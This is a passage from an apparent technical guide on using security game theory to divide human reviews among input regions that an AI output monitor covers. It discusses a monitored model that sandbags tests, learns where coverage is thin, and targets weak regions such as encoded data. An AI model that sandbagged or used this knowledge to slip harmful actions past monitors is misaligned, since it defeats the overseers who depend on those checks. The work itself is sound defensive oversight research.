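These estimates assume that the model tries its best. This is usually reasonable if the opponent is a human user, who has no influence on the operator's tests. But if the opponent is the model itself, it may recognise a test and do badly on purpose. In a section on models that reason in their chain of thought about how they will be graded or rewarded, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, partly because of findings on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested). Such awareness does not show that a model underperforms deliberately, but it makes low scores harder to trust.

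*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) analyses a similar deception in security games. The defender learns what the attacker wants by trying out allocations and watching the attacker's responses. In one example, a single guard protects two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 point if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gains 3 points for a successful attack on A, 1 for a successful attack on B and nothing for a failed attack.

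A defender who knows this guards A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. The attacker can then expect to gain 0.75 from either target and attacks A, so the defender loses 0.25 on average. But suppose that during the learning phase the attacker behaves as if A were worth only 1 point, like B. The defender concludes that the targets are equally attractive and guards each half of the time. The attacker then attacks A and gains 1.5 on average, and the defender's average loss doubles to 0.5.

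Gan and colleagues proved that an attacker can always do best by misleading the defender into playing the maximin strategy, the allocation that is safest against the worst possible attacker. The defender then gains nothing from learning about the attacker, because it could have computed that allocation without any information about them.

Feigned inability could damage a monitoring plan more than it damages the deceived defender in the game, who still has the protection of the maximin strategy. If a model deliberately fails every task in encoded data, the weight for region D falls to almost zero and the region may lose all its reviews. The model could then get 30% of its harmful actions past the monitor there, which is worse than if the operator had never measured ability.

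As a countermeasure, Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit to a policy, a rule that fixes in advance how it will respond to whatever it learns. In the example, a defender who learns that the targets are equally attractive could guard A 50% of the time and B only 49%. An attacker who pretends to value them equally must then attack B to keep up the pretence. This gives the attacker about 0.5, less than the 0.75 it could get without lying.

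If the list of possible attackers is finite, an efficient algorithm finds the policy that, in the worst case, keeps the defender's result closest to what it would get from a truthful attacker. Under this policy, an attacker gains nothing by lying. In simulations with randomly generated attackers, a defender that ignored the deception lost little. It lost much more when one of the possible attackers had interests exactly opposed to the defender's, because the others could then imitate that one. The best policy recovered most of the loss.

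The attacker in this model has to keep acting on its false preferences, but an AI model that fails a test can still use its full ability later. The operator can therefore borrow the idea of a fixed rule, but the rule has to make a low score useless to the AI model. The simplest such rule sets every doubtful weight to 1, so the operator plans on the miss rate alone in those regions.

A lower weight needs evidence that the model could not have faked. For example, the product may reject the format altogether, or a copy of the model may still fail at such tasks after the operator trains it intensively on them. Failure after training is weaker evidence, since a model might resist the training. The "everything else" region should also have a weight of 1, because its contents are unknown.

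If the model can't act on encoded data, this caution wastes reviews in region D, and reading everything there would use the whole daily budget of 2,000. Setting the weight too high is still the less serious error, because setting it too low can leave a usable route open.

### If the opponent cannot see the plan

Security games usually assume that the attacker knows the defender's probabilities, but many real opponents will know less.

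Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, examined when a defender can use the same plan whether or not the attacker can observe it. For an attacker who can't observe, they looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither side could gain by changing only its own. They proved that the best plan against an observing attacker is also an equilibrium plan against one who can't observe, as long as a guard who can be scheduled to protect a group of targets can also be scheduled to protect any part of that group.

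Dog patrols at Los Angeles airport meet this condition because each patrol covers one terminal at a time. Air marshals don't, because a marshal assigned to an outbound flight must also cover a return flight. Reviewers who read one case at a time meet the condition. A stronger monitor might not meet it if the operator can switch it on only for a whole product, with all its languages and formats.

An example from Korzhyk and colleagues shows why the condition matters. One guard can protect either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. Only the first pair attracts the attacker, and the defender would much prefer an attack on target 1 to one on target 2. If the attacker can observe, the defender guards the first pair only half of the time, because any more protection would push the attacker from target 1 to target 2. If the attacker can't observe, holding back doesn't influence him, so the defender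 should guard the first pair all the time.

In most monitoring problems, the opponent wants harm to pass and the operator wants to stop it, so their interests are nearly opposite. The minimax allocation then limits what the opponent can achieve in every region. This limit also applies to an opponent who hasn't seen the allocation, because they still have to act in some region.

Korzhyk and colleagues also show that the best plans against observing and non-observing attackers can differ when an attacker hits several targets at once, as a user with several accounts could. The two plans still coincide when the attacker's and defender's interests are exactly opposed, but the best plan may depend on how many attacks happen together.

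### Opponents who have seen a little

An opponent may also have partial knowledge. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues, 2012) models an attacker who starts with a rough belief about the defender's probabilities, watches the defences a fixed number of times, updates the belief and then picks a target. The paper compares plans on random games with five targets, one guard and payoffs between −100 and 100.

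In these games, a defender who planned for a fully informed attacker did 49 points worse than with the best plan if the attacker had made one observation, and 26 points worse if he had made ten. Defenders usually lost fewer points by misjudging the number of observations, and overestimates were generally less harmful than underestimates. Assuming ten observations when there was one lost the defender 21 points. Assuming one when there were ten lost 41, more than the 26 lost by planning for a fully informed attacker.

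These results seem to favour plans made for a poorly informed opponent. But An and colleagues drew the two sides' payoffs independently, so their interests were only partly opposed. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, studied zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. There, the plan for a fully informed attacker never does worse against a partly informed one than it would against a fully informed one. What the defender gives up by using it instead of a tailored plan is at most on the order of

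√(ln(*mdk*) / *k*)

where *m* is here the number of guards, *d* the number of targets each can cover at once and *k* the number of observations. The defender's payoffs lie between −1 and 1.

The bound shrinks as the attacker learns more, but it is loose when the attacker has few observations. With 2,000 reviews a day and one case per review, the explicit bound in the proof allows a loss of up to 0.70 after 100 observations and 0.08 after 10,000. Each observation in this model also reveals everything the defender protected at that moment, whereas a user who sends one request learns at most what happened to that request. A tailored plan might therefore do noticeably better against a poorly informed opponent.

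To make such a plan, the operator would need to know how much the opponent has observed and, in An and colleagues' model, what it believed beforehand. Operators rarely know either. The plan for an informed opponent gives up some possible gains but requires neither estimate, so it is the better default when the two sides' interests are nearly opposite.

### Opponents who choose imperfectly

Even an opponent who knows the miss rates may not pick the weakest region every time. The quantal response model, which Gan and colleagues adapt for one of their countermeasures, describes this kind of error. The opponent can choose any region, but is more likely to choose those with a higher payoff:

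P(region *i*) = exp(λ*u*ᵢ) / Σ exp(λ*u*ⱼ)

Here *u*ᵢ is the payoff from region *i*, and λ measures how consistently the opponent picks the better option. At λ = 0 the opponent chooses at random, and as λ grows its choice approaches the best one. The table applies the formula to the running example with all ability weights set to 1 and no reviews, using the miss rate in percentage points as the payoff.

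| λ | Share of attempts in region D | Share of all attempts that the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 14.2% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 23.8% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 29.4% |
| Perfect choice | 100% | 30% |

A moderately consistent opponent does nearly as well as a perfect one, so the operator gains little by counting on mistakes. An and colleagues describe two earlier methods that account for errors of perception. One models how people misjudge probabilities, and the other assumes only that the attacker's belief lies within some distance of the truth. Both have parameters that someone must tune by hand, and an operator would have little data on opponents of monitors to guide the tuning.

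The minimax allocation again protects without such data, because it limits the opponent's success in every region, including any the opponent chooses by mistake. A model of imperfect choice is more useful for estimating how much harm will probably get past review than for deciding which regions can go without reviews.

### What users and models can learn

Human users can learn from each blocked request and compare results. Suspending an account at its first confirmed violation limits how much one user can learn. If attempts succeed or fail independently and the monitor's flags are the only check, an account that sends only harmful requests gets an average of *m* / (1 − *m*) of them through before the first flag. This average is 0.43 in region D and 0.02 in English prose. Suspension is less effective when users share what they have learned, because the next account can begin in the weakest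 region. For a public service, the operator should assume that determined users will eventually know roughly where the monitor is weak.

A monitored model may have far fewer trials. A new session often starts without memory of earlier ones, and a monitor that reads records afterwards may give no immediate sign when it flags an action. One failure could also lead the developer to retrain or withdraw the model. The measurements show that the worst region is often not rare languages, where a model might guess that monitors do badly.

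However, a model can get information in other ways. Its training data may include published tests of monitors, and an agent working on a company's code may come across the monitor itself. Many copies of the model may run at once, but they benefit from each other's attempts only if they can communicate or leave records.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote in its *Progress Report* (June 2026) that a human tester could defeat one company's monitors with modest effort, but that models available at the time would find this very hard. METR also found agents much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries than at engineering work whose results are easy to check. These findings support treating a model as a less informed opponent than a skilled person, at least for the models METR studied. But newer models have appeared since then, and METR expected capabilities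 to advance rapidly.

### When secrecy about coverage helps

The operator should always keep secret which individual cases reviewers will read, because random selection is useless if the opponent can predict it. The case for hiding the coverage probabilities or the size of the review budget is less clear.

*Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which hiding resources helps. A police station has one patrol on some days and two on others, with equal probability. Districts A and B are worth 12 points each to an attacker, and district C is worth 2. On a day with two patrols, the best plan the police can openly commit to covers A and B seven eighths of the time each and C one quarter, and they lose 1.5 points on average. If they always hide the second patrol, the attacker can't tell the two kinds of day apart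 and still prefers A or B, so on days with two patrols the police can cover both districts fully and lose nothing. This works even though the attacker knows that the police may be hiding a patrol.

Publishing the patrol plan is better for the police than keeping it secret if they gain 8 points from catching the attacker in district C. The attacker sees the plan and goes to C, and the police gain 0.5 points on average. In simulations, secrecy did better only when the game was close to zero-sum. On a scale from 0 for unrelated payoffs to 1 for exactly opposite ones, the break-even point was between 0.90 and 0.95. The secret plan also still performed well when the attacker chose a target at random up to 20% of the time.

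Monitoring is often close to zero-sum, so an operator whose review capacity varies has some reason not to announce how many reviewers are working each day. Publicity can be better when the main aim is deterrence, since reviews can't deter users who don't know about them. An operator can also announce that reviewers check some passed cases in every region but keep the rates secret.

Opponents will still see part of the system. A user can tell when a request is blocked, but may never learn that a request that passed was reviewed later. *Computing equilibria with partial commitment* develops solutions for games in which the attacker can observe some of the defender's actions but not others.

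The operator shouldn't rely on any of this staying hidden. Staff may leak the coverage figures, users may infer some of them from suspensions, and an internal agent may find them in a configuration file. Before adopting a plan, the operator can calculate how much harm would get through if the opponent had read it. If all 2,000 reviews secretly go to region D, an opponent who learns this can get 20% of harmful requests through in region E. A plan that spreads reviews to limit the damage in every region loses much less from a leak, and the operator can still keep its details private.

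## Dividing a review budget between regions

Once an operator has miss rates and ability weights, it still has to decide how many reviews to give each region. It can calculate this in a spreadsheet using security game theory. In the five-region example, the best allocation of the 2,000 daily reviews lowers the opponent's best chance of success from 29.4% under uniform review to 12.6%.

### The game in formal terms

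Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, give a compact form of the security game, designed with airport police and air marshals in mind. The defender has *R* units, such as patrols, and each can protect one target, so the probabilities *c*ᵢ that each target *i* is protected can add up to at most *R*. The attacker chooses the target with the highest expected payoff, *c*ᵢ*p*ᵢ + (1 − *c*ᵢ)*u*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the attacker's payoff if a unit is there and *u*ᵢ the payoff if not. The defender's expected payoff at that target has the same form, with the defender's own payoffs in place of *p*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ. The best coverage maximizes the defender's expected payoff, given the attacker's response.

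In an example from the paper, if an attacker hits a target with no unit there, the attacker gets 30 points and the defender gets −20. If a unit is there, the attacker gets −10 and the defender gets 5. At a coverage of one half, the attacker expects 10 points on average and the defender −7.5. At three quarters, the attacker expects 0 points and will prefer any target that offers more.

When several targets are equally good for the attacker, the usual assumption is that it picks the one that is best for the defender. This assumption favors the defender, but Kiekintveld and colleagues point out that the defender can often make the attacker strictly prefer that target by changing coverage very slightly.

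Payoffs in this model depend only on which target the attacker picks and whether a unit covers it, so the defender only needs to choose the probability that each target is covered. With 100 targets and 10 units, that means choosing 100 probabilities instead of weighing about 17 trillion possible assignments. The defender can always carry out the plan, because any set of probabilities within the budget can be produced by randomizing over assignments.

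For a monitor, the targets are the regions. If an opponent's payoff is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and reviewers are perfect, then *p*ᵢ is 0 and *u*ᵢ is the miss rate *m*ᵢ. The expected payoff is then the opponent's chance of success, *m*ᵢ(1 − *c*ᵢ).

A single patrol can protect a whole terminal, but covering a region completely means reading every request that the monitor passed there. If region *i* receives *n*ᵢ requests a day, the budget constraint is Σ *n*ᵢ*c*ᵢ ≤ *R*, where *R* is now the number of reviews per day. One percentage point of coverage takes 10 reviews a day in region E (very long inputs) and 800 in region A (English prose). Strictly, *n*ᵢ should count only the passed requests, but the difference is small if the monitor flags few requests.

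If the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, the best plan is the minimax allocation, which minimizes the highest value of *m*ᵢ(1 − *c*ᵢ).

### Why the best allocation levels the weak regions

Suppose the operator wants to hold the opponent's chance of success to some level *t* in every region. A region whose miss rate is already at or below *t* needs no reviews. In any other region, *m*ᵢ(1 − *c*ᵢ) has to come down to *t*, which requires

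*c*ᵢ = 1 − *t*/*m*ᵢ

The total number of reviews is the sum of *n*ᵢ(1 − *t*/*m*ᵢ) over the regions with miss rates above *t*. This sum grows as *t* falls, so the operator should choose the lowest *t* that the budget allows. No other plan can do better, because holding every region below that *t* would take more reviews than the operator has.

The best plan gives the opponent the same chance of success in every region that gets reviews. If one region offered a better chance than the others, the operator could improve the plan by moving some reviews there.

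For a given set of reviewed regions, setting the total equal to *R* gives

*t* = (Σ *n*ᵢ − *R*) / Σ (*n*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)

with both sums over the reviewed regions. It remains to find out which regions those are. Kiekintveld and colleagues solved this problem with an algorithm called ORIGAMI, which starts with the attacker's favourite target and adds others one at a time. Adapted to reviews and applied to the running example, it goes like this:

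1. Sort the regions by miss rate: D (encoded or structured data) at 30%, E at 20%, C (rare languages) at 15%, B (other widely used languages) at 4% and A at 2%.
2. Assign reviews to D alone until the opponent's chance there falls to 20%, the miss rate of E. This takes 667 reviews.
3. Assign reviews to D and E together until both are at 15%, the miss rate of C. This takes another 583, for a total of 1,250.
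4. Lowering C, D and E together to 4%, the miss rate of B, would take 3,483 more. Only 750 remain, so B gets none. Divide the 750 so that the three regions stay level, which gives 474 to C, 158 to D and 118 to E.

The final allocation is 474 reviews for C, 1,158 for D and 368 for E. The formula gives the same level, (6,000 − 2,000) / 31,667 = 12.6%.

ORIGAMI also stops when some target has a coverage of 1. The attacker's payoff there can't fall any further, so lowering the payoffs at other targets below it would not help. With perfect reviewers, this happens only if they read everything.

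The algorithm needs on the order of *k*² steps for *k* targets. *Designing the Game to Play* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2018) reduced this to the order of *k* log *k* by finding the set of targets with a binary search. Either version handles 50 regions almost instantly.

ORIGAMI requires that protecting a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but it calculates coverage from the attacker's payoffs alone, so the size of the defender's losses makes no difference. An operator who considers harm in one region especially bad should therefore add coverage there only if the opponent also values that harm more. The operator can then multiply the region's miss rate by the harm's relative value to the opponent before solving.

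### What 2,000 reviews can achieve

The table compares the minimax allocation with two simpler plans. The first, uniform review, draws cases at random from all passed traffic. The second puts each review where it lowers the average miss rate most.

| Plan | Reviews in A and B | C | D | E | Opponent's best chance | Average miss rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform review | 1,880 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 29.4% (D) | 3.3% |
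| Fastest fall in the average | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 20% (E) | 2.8% |
| Minimax allocation | 0 | 474 | 1,158 | 368 | 12.6% (C, D and E) | 2.9% |

If harm is equally common in every region, a review is most likely to find missed harm where the miss rate is highest. The second plan therefore assigns all 2,000 reviews to region D.

Compared with that plan, the minimax allocation raises the average by only about 0.1 percentage points and lowers the opponent's best chance by more than 7 points. It is the better choice if more than about 1.4% of harmful cases come from opponents who find the weakest region, and few operators could be confident that the share is lower than that.

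The 12.6% is the chance that a single attempt gets through. An opponent who can make five independent attempts without losing access has a 49% chance of getting at least one through, so suspending accounts quickly still matters.

A larger budget helps, but each further reduction takes more reviews than the last:

| Opponent's best chance | Reviews per day | Reviews for each further percentage point |
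|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 67 |
| 20% | 667 | 117 |
| 15% | 1,250 | 317 |
| 4% | 4,733 | 3,817 |
| 2% | 12,367 | 43,817 |

Each percentage point below 4% takes about twelve times as many reviews as a point just above it, because region B then needs reviews too. Region B has more than twice as much traffic as C, D and E together, and most of what reviewers read there will be harmless. An operator with this monitor therefore has little reason to hire reviewers for more than about 4,730 reviews a day.

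Replacing the monitor can help more than hiring reviewers. The alternative monitor considered earlier missed 6% of harm in every region. Matching that with the first monitor would take 4,100 reviews a day, about twice the current budget.

Reviewers' mistakes have the same effect as a smaller budget. If reviewers recognise 90% of the harm they read, 2,000 reviews are as effective as 1,800, and the opponent's best chance rises to 13.3%. If they recognise only half, it rises to 17.1%. All the reviews should then go to D and E, because region C's 15% is below the common level.

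### Adding ability weights

Testing the monitored model on harmless tasks gives an ability weight *b*ᵢ for each region, and the calculation then uses *b*ᵢ*m*ᵢ in place of *m*ᵢ. Suppose the service switches to a smaller model with weights of 0.8 for rare languages, 0.5 for encoded or structured data and 0.9 for very long inputs. The weighted miss rates are then 12%, 15% and 18%.

| Weights used | Reviews in C | D | E | Opponent's best chance, if the weights are right |
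|---|---|---|---|---|
| All set to 1 | 474 | 1,158 | 368 | 12.6% |
| 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 | 721 | 785 | 494 | 9.1% |
| 0.8, 1 and 0.9 | 313 | 1,284 | 403 | 10.7% |

With all the weights, the operator can move 373 reviews out of region D, and the opponent's best chance falls to 9.1%. But this plan depends on the weight of 0.5 being accurate. If the model can handle encoded data as well as English, the opponent succeeds in region D 18.2% of the time, which is more often than if the operator had used no weights.

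The last row shows a compromise that uses the weights for C and E but sets the doubtful weight, the one for encoded data, to 1. If the model's true weight for encoded data is 0.5, the compromise raises the opponent's best chance from 9.1% to 10.7%. If it is 1, the compromise lowers that chance from 18.2% to 10.7%. The compromise is better on average if the operator thinks there is more than about an 18% chance that the true weight is 1.

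Miss rates are also uncertain, so the operator can use their upper confidence limits when dividing the budget. A poorly tested region then gets extra reviews until further tests justify a lower figure.

### Choosing cases at random

With 58% coverage in region D, every passed request there must have a 58% chance of review. If reviewers instead read the first 1,158 requests each day, nobody reads the evening's requests, and an opponent who waits until then succeeds 30% of the time. The same problem arises if reviewers skip short conversations or long-standing customers, because an opponent may be able to send short messages or use an old account.

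Software, rather than people, should select the cases for review. An and Tambe observe in *Game Theory for Security* that human schedulers are poor at producing unpredictable schedules, and that scheduling under many constraints is a heavy mental burden. Software can make an independent random draw for each case as it passes the monitor, using random numbers that neither users nor the monitored model can see.

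With independent draws, the number of reviews varies a little from day to day. In the example, it would fall between about 1,930 and 2,070 on 95% of days. An operator who needs a fixed number can wait until the end of the day and draw exactly 1,158 cases from region D, but this delays the reviews.

Each item drawn for review should be large enough to show the harm. For an agent, the item may need to be a whole trajectory, because a reviewer who sees only one command may not recognise what it is part of.

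### Keeping a few reviews everywhere

The minimax allocation gives regions A and B no reviews, although they make up 94% of the traffic. This is correct if the measured miss rates are right. Region B becomes the opponent's best option only if its true miss rate is above 12.6%, more than three times the measured 4%, and region A only if its true rate is more than six times the measured 2%. But a faulty update to the monitor could cause an error of that size, and the operator might not notice it without reviews in those regions.

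Setting a minimum of 40 reviews a day in every region raises the opponent's best chance only slightly, from 12.6% to 12.9%. Regions C, D and E already get more than 40, so only 80 reviews have to move.

These reviews give almost no direct protection. They cover 0.05% of English prose, so an opponent's chance there stays almost exactly 2%. They are useful mainly because people see what is in the region. Over a month, reviewers would read 1,200 requests that the software sorted as English prose. If 1% of the requests sorted this way were really in some other format, reviewers would find about a dozen, and the operator could give that format its own region. A format that makes up only 0.1% might turn up once in a month or not at all.

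The 40 reviews are a poor way to detect whether the monitor has begun to miss more harm. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful. Region A then receives eight harmful requests a day, and the monitor misses one about every six days. A reviewer who checks 0.05% of the region's requests would find a missed case about once in 34 years. Even if the miss rate in region A rose to 30%, finding the first missed case would take more than two years on average.

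The operator needs planted test cases, known harmful examples sent through the monitor in every region. With ten planted cases a day in region A, the monitor would miss about one or two a week if its miss rate is 2%, and about 21 if the rate has risen to 30%. Software can score the results, so the test cases use none of the review budget. The operator should send them straight to the monitor so that the monitored model doesn't act on them, and replace them regularly so that the monitor isn't trained on them.

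Reviewers should also receive a smaller number of planted cases, to measure how much harm they recognise. Twenty a day would use 1% of the budget and produce about 600 results a month. That small share is worth using because a recognition rate of 50% instead of 100% changes which regions should get reviews at all.

### When to solve again

The operator should repeat the calculation whenever one of its inputs changes. A new monitor version or threshold changes the miss rates, a new monitored model changes the ability weights, and staff holidays change the budget.

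Traffic needs the closest watch because it can change from day to day. Suppose requests in region D double from 2,000 to 4,000 a day while reviewers keep reading 1,158 of them. Coverage there falls to 29%, and the opponent's chance rises to 21.3%. Recalculating the split lowers that chance to 16.4%, with 1,818 reviews in D, 182 in E and none in C. The opponent may also cause the growth deliberately, by sending harmless requests in a weak region to dilute the coverage there. Limiting how many such requests each account can send makes this harder.

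The operator should be slower to react to a few misses. If the monitor misses three of this week's ten planted cases in Swahili, recalculating the budget split with a 30% miss rate would shift reviews between regions because of what may be bad luck. Pooling the new results with earlier tests of the same monitor version avoids most of this problem.

### What happened at airports, on flights and in ports

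Several security agencies have used this kind of allocation for years, but few deployments have produced evidence about how well it works. *Security Applications* (2009) explains that ideal controlled experiments are often impossible once a system is in use, and that laboratory experiments leave out features of the real problem. Attacks are also too rare for an agency to compare their number before and after deployment.

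ARMOR, the Los Angeles airport system, scheduled vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. Perrault and colleagues report that seizures of firearms and drugs increased significantly after police introduced it, and that police kept using it for ten years after internal evaluations. There was no comparison group, so the increase could have other causes, and seizures are at best an indirect measure of protection against terrorism.

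The US Federal Air Marshal Service adopted a system called IRIS for international flights in October 2009. Perrault and colleagues report that the Transportation Security Administration evaluated it independently and found it useful, but they give no figures and do not describe how the evaluation was done.

The US Coast Guard has used a system called PROTECT to schedule patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. In an evaluation, the new schedules were less predictable than the earlier ones. An and Tambe report that a team of mock attackers also assessed the system. The Coast Guard reported more illicit activity in the port after the change, although it had no additional resources. Better patrols could explain this, but so could a real rise in illicit activity or more careful reporting.

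The best evidence comes from ticket inspections on the Los Angeles rail network, where offenders are common enough to count. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment on one line over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. A team of two officers followed game-theoretic schedules on 11 days and uniformly random schedules on 10, without knowing which kind they had.

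| Per 30 minutes of patrol | Game-theoretic schedule | Uniformly random schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.8 | 60.9 |
| Warnings, citations and arrests | 15.5 | 9.6 |

The game-theoretic schedules led to 63% more captures than the random ones, a statistically significant difference. The comparison may understate the advantage, because the officers could leave a schedule they thought unproductive. They did so on eight of the ten days with random schedules and never on the days with game-theoretic ones.

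Under both schedules, however, officers caught about 16 evaders for every 100 passengers checked. Nearly all the gain came from checking more passengers, which officers could do because the game-theoretic schedules sent them to busier trains and stations. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that posting officers at the most crowded places might have done as well in the short run, though they didn't test this. They expect riders would eventually learn to avoid fixed posts.

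The experiment also didn't last long enough for riders to observe the patrols and adapt. Delle Fave and colleagues say it in effect tested a maximin strategy, which guarantees at least a certain result whatever the other side knows. The experiment is evidence that planning patrols by calculation works better than spreading them at random, but it doesn't show how much the plan helps against opponents who respond to it. Delle Fave and colleagues suggest a year-long experiment, which could measure this, but security agencies tend to avoid long experiments because they interfere with daily work.

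In the rail project, officers could rarely complete the early schedules because they had to write citations or deal with emergencies. In simulations of one line, a 5% chance of delay raised fare evasion from 11% to between 44% and 74% if the schedule had no good rule for what to do after an interruption. Evasion hardly changed when the plan anticipated delays.

Reviewers of AI output also get interrupted. Suppose they finish only 1,500 of their 2,000 cases. If they work through the cases in random order, every region loses a quarter of its coverage, and the opponent's chance in region D rises to 17.0%. If the operator knows about the shortfall in the morning and recalculates the split for 1,500 reviews, the opponent's highest chance in any region is 14.2%.

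### The proposal to use security games for AI oversight

In February 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed that developers use security games to decide which human feedback to audit during training, where to send reviewers during evaluation, and which of several models should handle which task in deployment. In their example for reviewers, the targets are fields such as coding, medicine and law. Coding may produce more errors with fairly small consequences, while medical errors may be rarer but do much more harm.

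They base their case partly on the earlier deployments, which they call proven, and cite savings of more than $100 million for the US government. The published evaluations only partly support this case. Agencies found the systems practical and kept using them, but the evaluations contain little information about how opponents responded.

The paper appeared in a conference track for new ideas and contains no experiments. Kim and colleagues list several difficulties:

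- Payoffs are hard to estimate. For training data, the defender needs to know how much harm each corrupted example would cause, despite noise and possible collusion between the people who provide feedback.
- Human reviewers, weaker AI models and automated tests make different kinds of errors, and no common framework describes them all as resources in one game.
- The tasks are open-ended, and many consist of several steps, so it is unclear what should count as a target.
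- Risks change as models and adversaries adapt, and developers have little data from which to learn how attackers choose.
- The game assumes a very strong adversary, and the guarantees against weaker, more realistic ones are still unclear.

Dividing reviews between regions avoids some of these problems. The targets are kinds of input that software can recognise, and the operator can use planted cases to measure the miss rates that serve as payoffs. But the "everything else" region is still open-ended, as is the range of attacks within each region, and reviewers still differ. For example, a stronger model used as a reviewer may share the monitor's weakness in a rare language, which would make its reviews least useful in a region that receives many of them. The operator can measure a reviewer's recognition rate for each region and use it in the calculation, but shared errors will make the measured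 rate too high unless the test cases are ones the monitor missed.

Kim and colleagues also focus on people and institutions, and deliberately avoid treating the AI model itself as the strategic player. The calculation is the same if the opponent is the monitored model, but decades of experience with human attackers are a weaker guide to how the model will behave.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of a security-game allocation on a working AI monitor. The reduction from 29.4% to 12.6% was calculated from assumed miss rates. To test the method, an operator could alternate between minimax and uniform review, as in the rail experiment, and count how many planted attacks get through. The people planting the attacks would need to be free to choose the region and have enough time to learn where the reviews go.

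## Combining monitors and ordering alerts

The minimax allocation of 2,000 reviews assumed a single monitor whose alerts took no reviewer time. Many operators have several monitors, some cheap and some expensive, and need people to review some of the alerts. An extra monitor can help the same number of reviews achieve more, but false alarms can use up most of those reviews.

### Screening with several monitors

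An airport must decide which passengers to send through which screening devices, such as X-ray machines and metal detectors, when each device can handle a limited number of passengers an hour. *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem as a threat screening game. The airport groups passengers by flight and risk level, then sends the passengers in each group to teams of devices. Each team has a known chance of catching an attacker. The attacker chooses the flight but not the risk level, which the airport assigns.

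| Airport | AI service |
|---|---|
| Flight, which the attacker chooses | Region, which the opponent chooses |
| Risk level, which the airport assigns | Account type, such as new or verified |
| Device with an hourly capacity | Monitor or group of reviewers with a daily capacity |
| Team of devices | The monitors and reviewers that read a given case |
| Effectiveness of a team | Share of harm in a region that the team catches |

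In Sinha and colleagues' version, a team is equally effective against every attacker. *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) lets effectiveness vary with the method of attack, such as a knife or a gun. For monitors, effectiveness has to vary with the region of inputs.

Let *x*ᵢₖ be the number of requests a day from region *i* that go to team *k*, *n*ᵢ the total number of requests in the region, and *μ*ᵢₖ the share of harm there that the team misses. The operator wants the lowest possible *t* such that:

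- Σₖ *μ*ᵢₖ*x*ᵢₖ / *n*ᵢ ≤ *t* for every region, so that no region gives the opponent a better chance than *t*
- Σₖ *x*ᵢₖ = *n*ᵢ for every region, so that every request goes to some team
- the *x*ᵢₖ of all teams that use a given monitor or group of reviewers add up to no more than its capacity
- no *x*ᵢₖ is negative.

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly for 50 regions and a few teams. If account types matter, each type gets its own *t*, and the operator minimises the average *t*, weighted by the chance that the opponent has each type.

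Airports have a harder problem because they assign whole passengers, and the best fractional solution may not correspond to any mix of real assignments. Sinha and colleagues proved that even good approximations are hard to compute in the worst case, though their method lost less than 1.5% in tests with up to 280 flights. An operator with thousands of requests per region can mostly avoid this problem by assigning each request at random and keeping some spare capacity. The problem returns if the operator can switch on a monitor only for whole products. Xu (2016) proved in *The Mysteries of Security Games* that solving a security game is as hard as finding the best single allocation under the same restrictions.

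Suppose the operator of the five-region service adds a backup monitor. It can read 4,000 of the cases the main monitor passed, blocks what it flags, and catches half of the harm the main monitor missed. The best plan covers all 6,000 requests in regions C (rare languages), D (encoded or structured data) and E (very long inputs). Reviewers read the same number in each region as before, and the backup reads the rest. The opponent's best chance halves, from 12.6% to 6.3%.

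But if the backup catches nothing new in region D, the opponent's chance there under the same plan is still 12.6%, as it was without the backup. An operator who has measured where the backup fails can instead use about 1,530 reviews in D, 290 in E and 180 in C, and leave the rest of C and E to the backup. This lowers the opponent's best chance to 7.1%, which preserves most of the backup's value.

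Shah and colleagues also deal with passengers who arrive in bursts. Their method considers the queues when assigning each passenger on arrival, and minimises delay while keeping risk below a fixed limit. In simulations, it reduced average delay by 25% compared with earlier models at the same risk. An operator could similarly set a maximum for *t* and use any remaining flexibility to shorten the wait for reviews.

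### What a second monitor is worth

Suppose the main monitor misses 30% of harm in region D and a backup misses 40%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%. If the backup misses everything the main monitor misses, the joint miss rate is 30% and the backup is useless there. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula:

joint miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

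Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two monitors' misses on the same inputs. With miss rates of 30% and 40%, *ρ* can't exceed 0.80, because the backup misses some inputs that the main monitor catches.

| Correlation | Joint miss rate in region D |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 16.5% |
| 0.4 | 21% |
| 0.6 | 25.5% |
| 0.80 | 30% |

The backup's overall miss rate matters less than its miss rate on the harmful cases that the main monitor misses. A different backup that misses more of all harm in region D (60%), but only 20% of what the main monitor misses, gives a lower joint miss rate of 6%. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that an added monitor helps only if it can tell apart some pair of cases that the existing monitors together cannot. Two monitors that can't decode the same encoding fail this condition for text in that encoding, however different they are otherwise.

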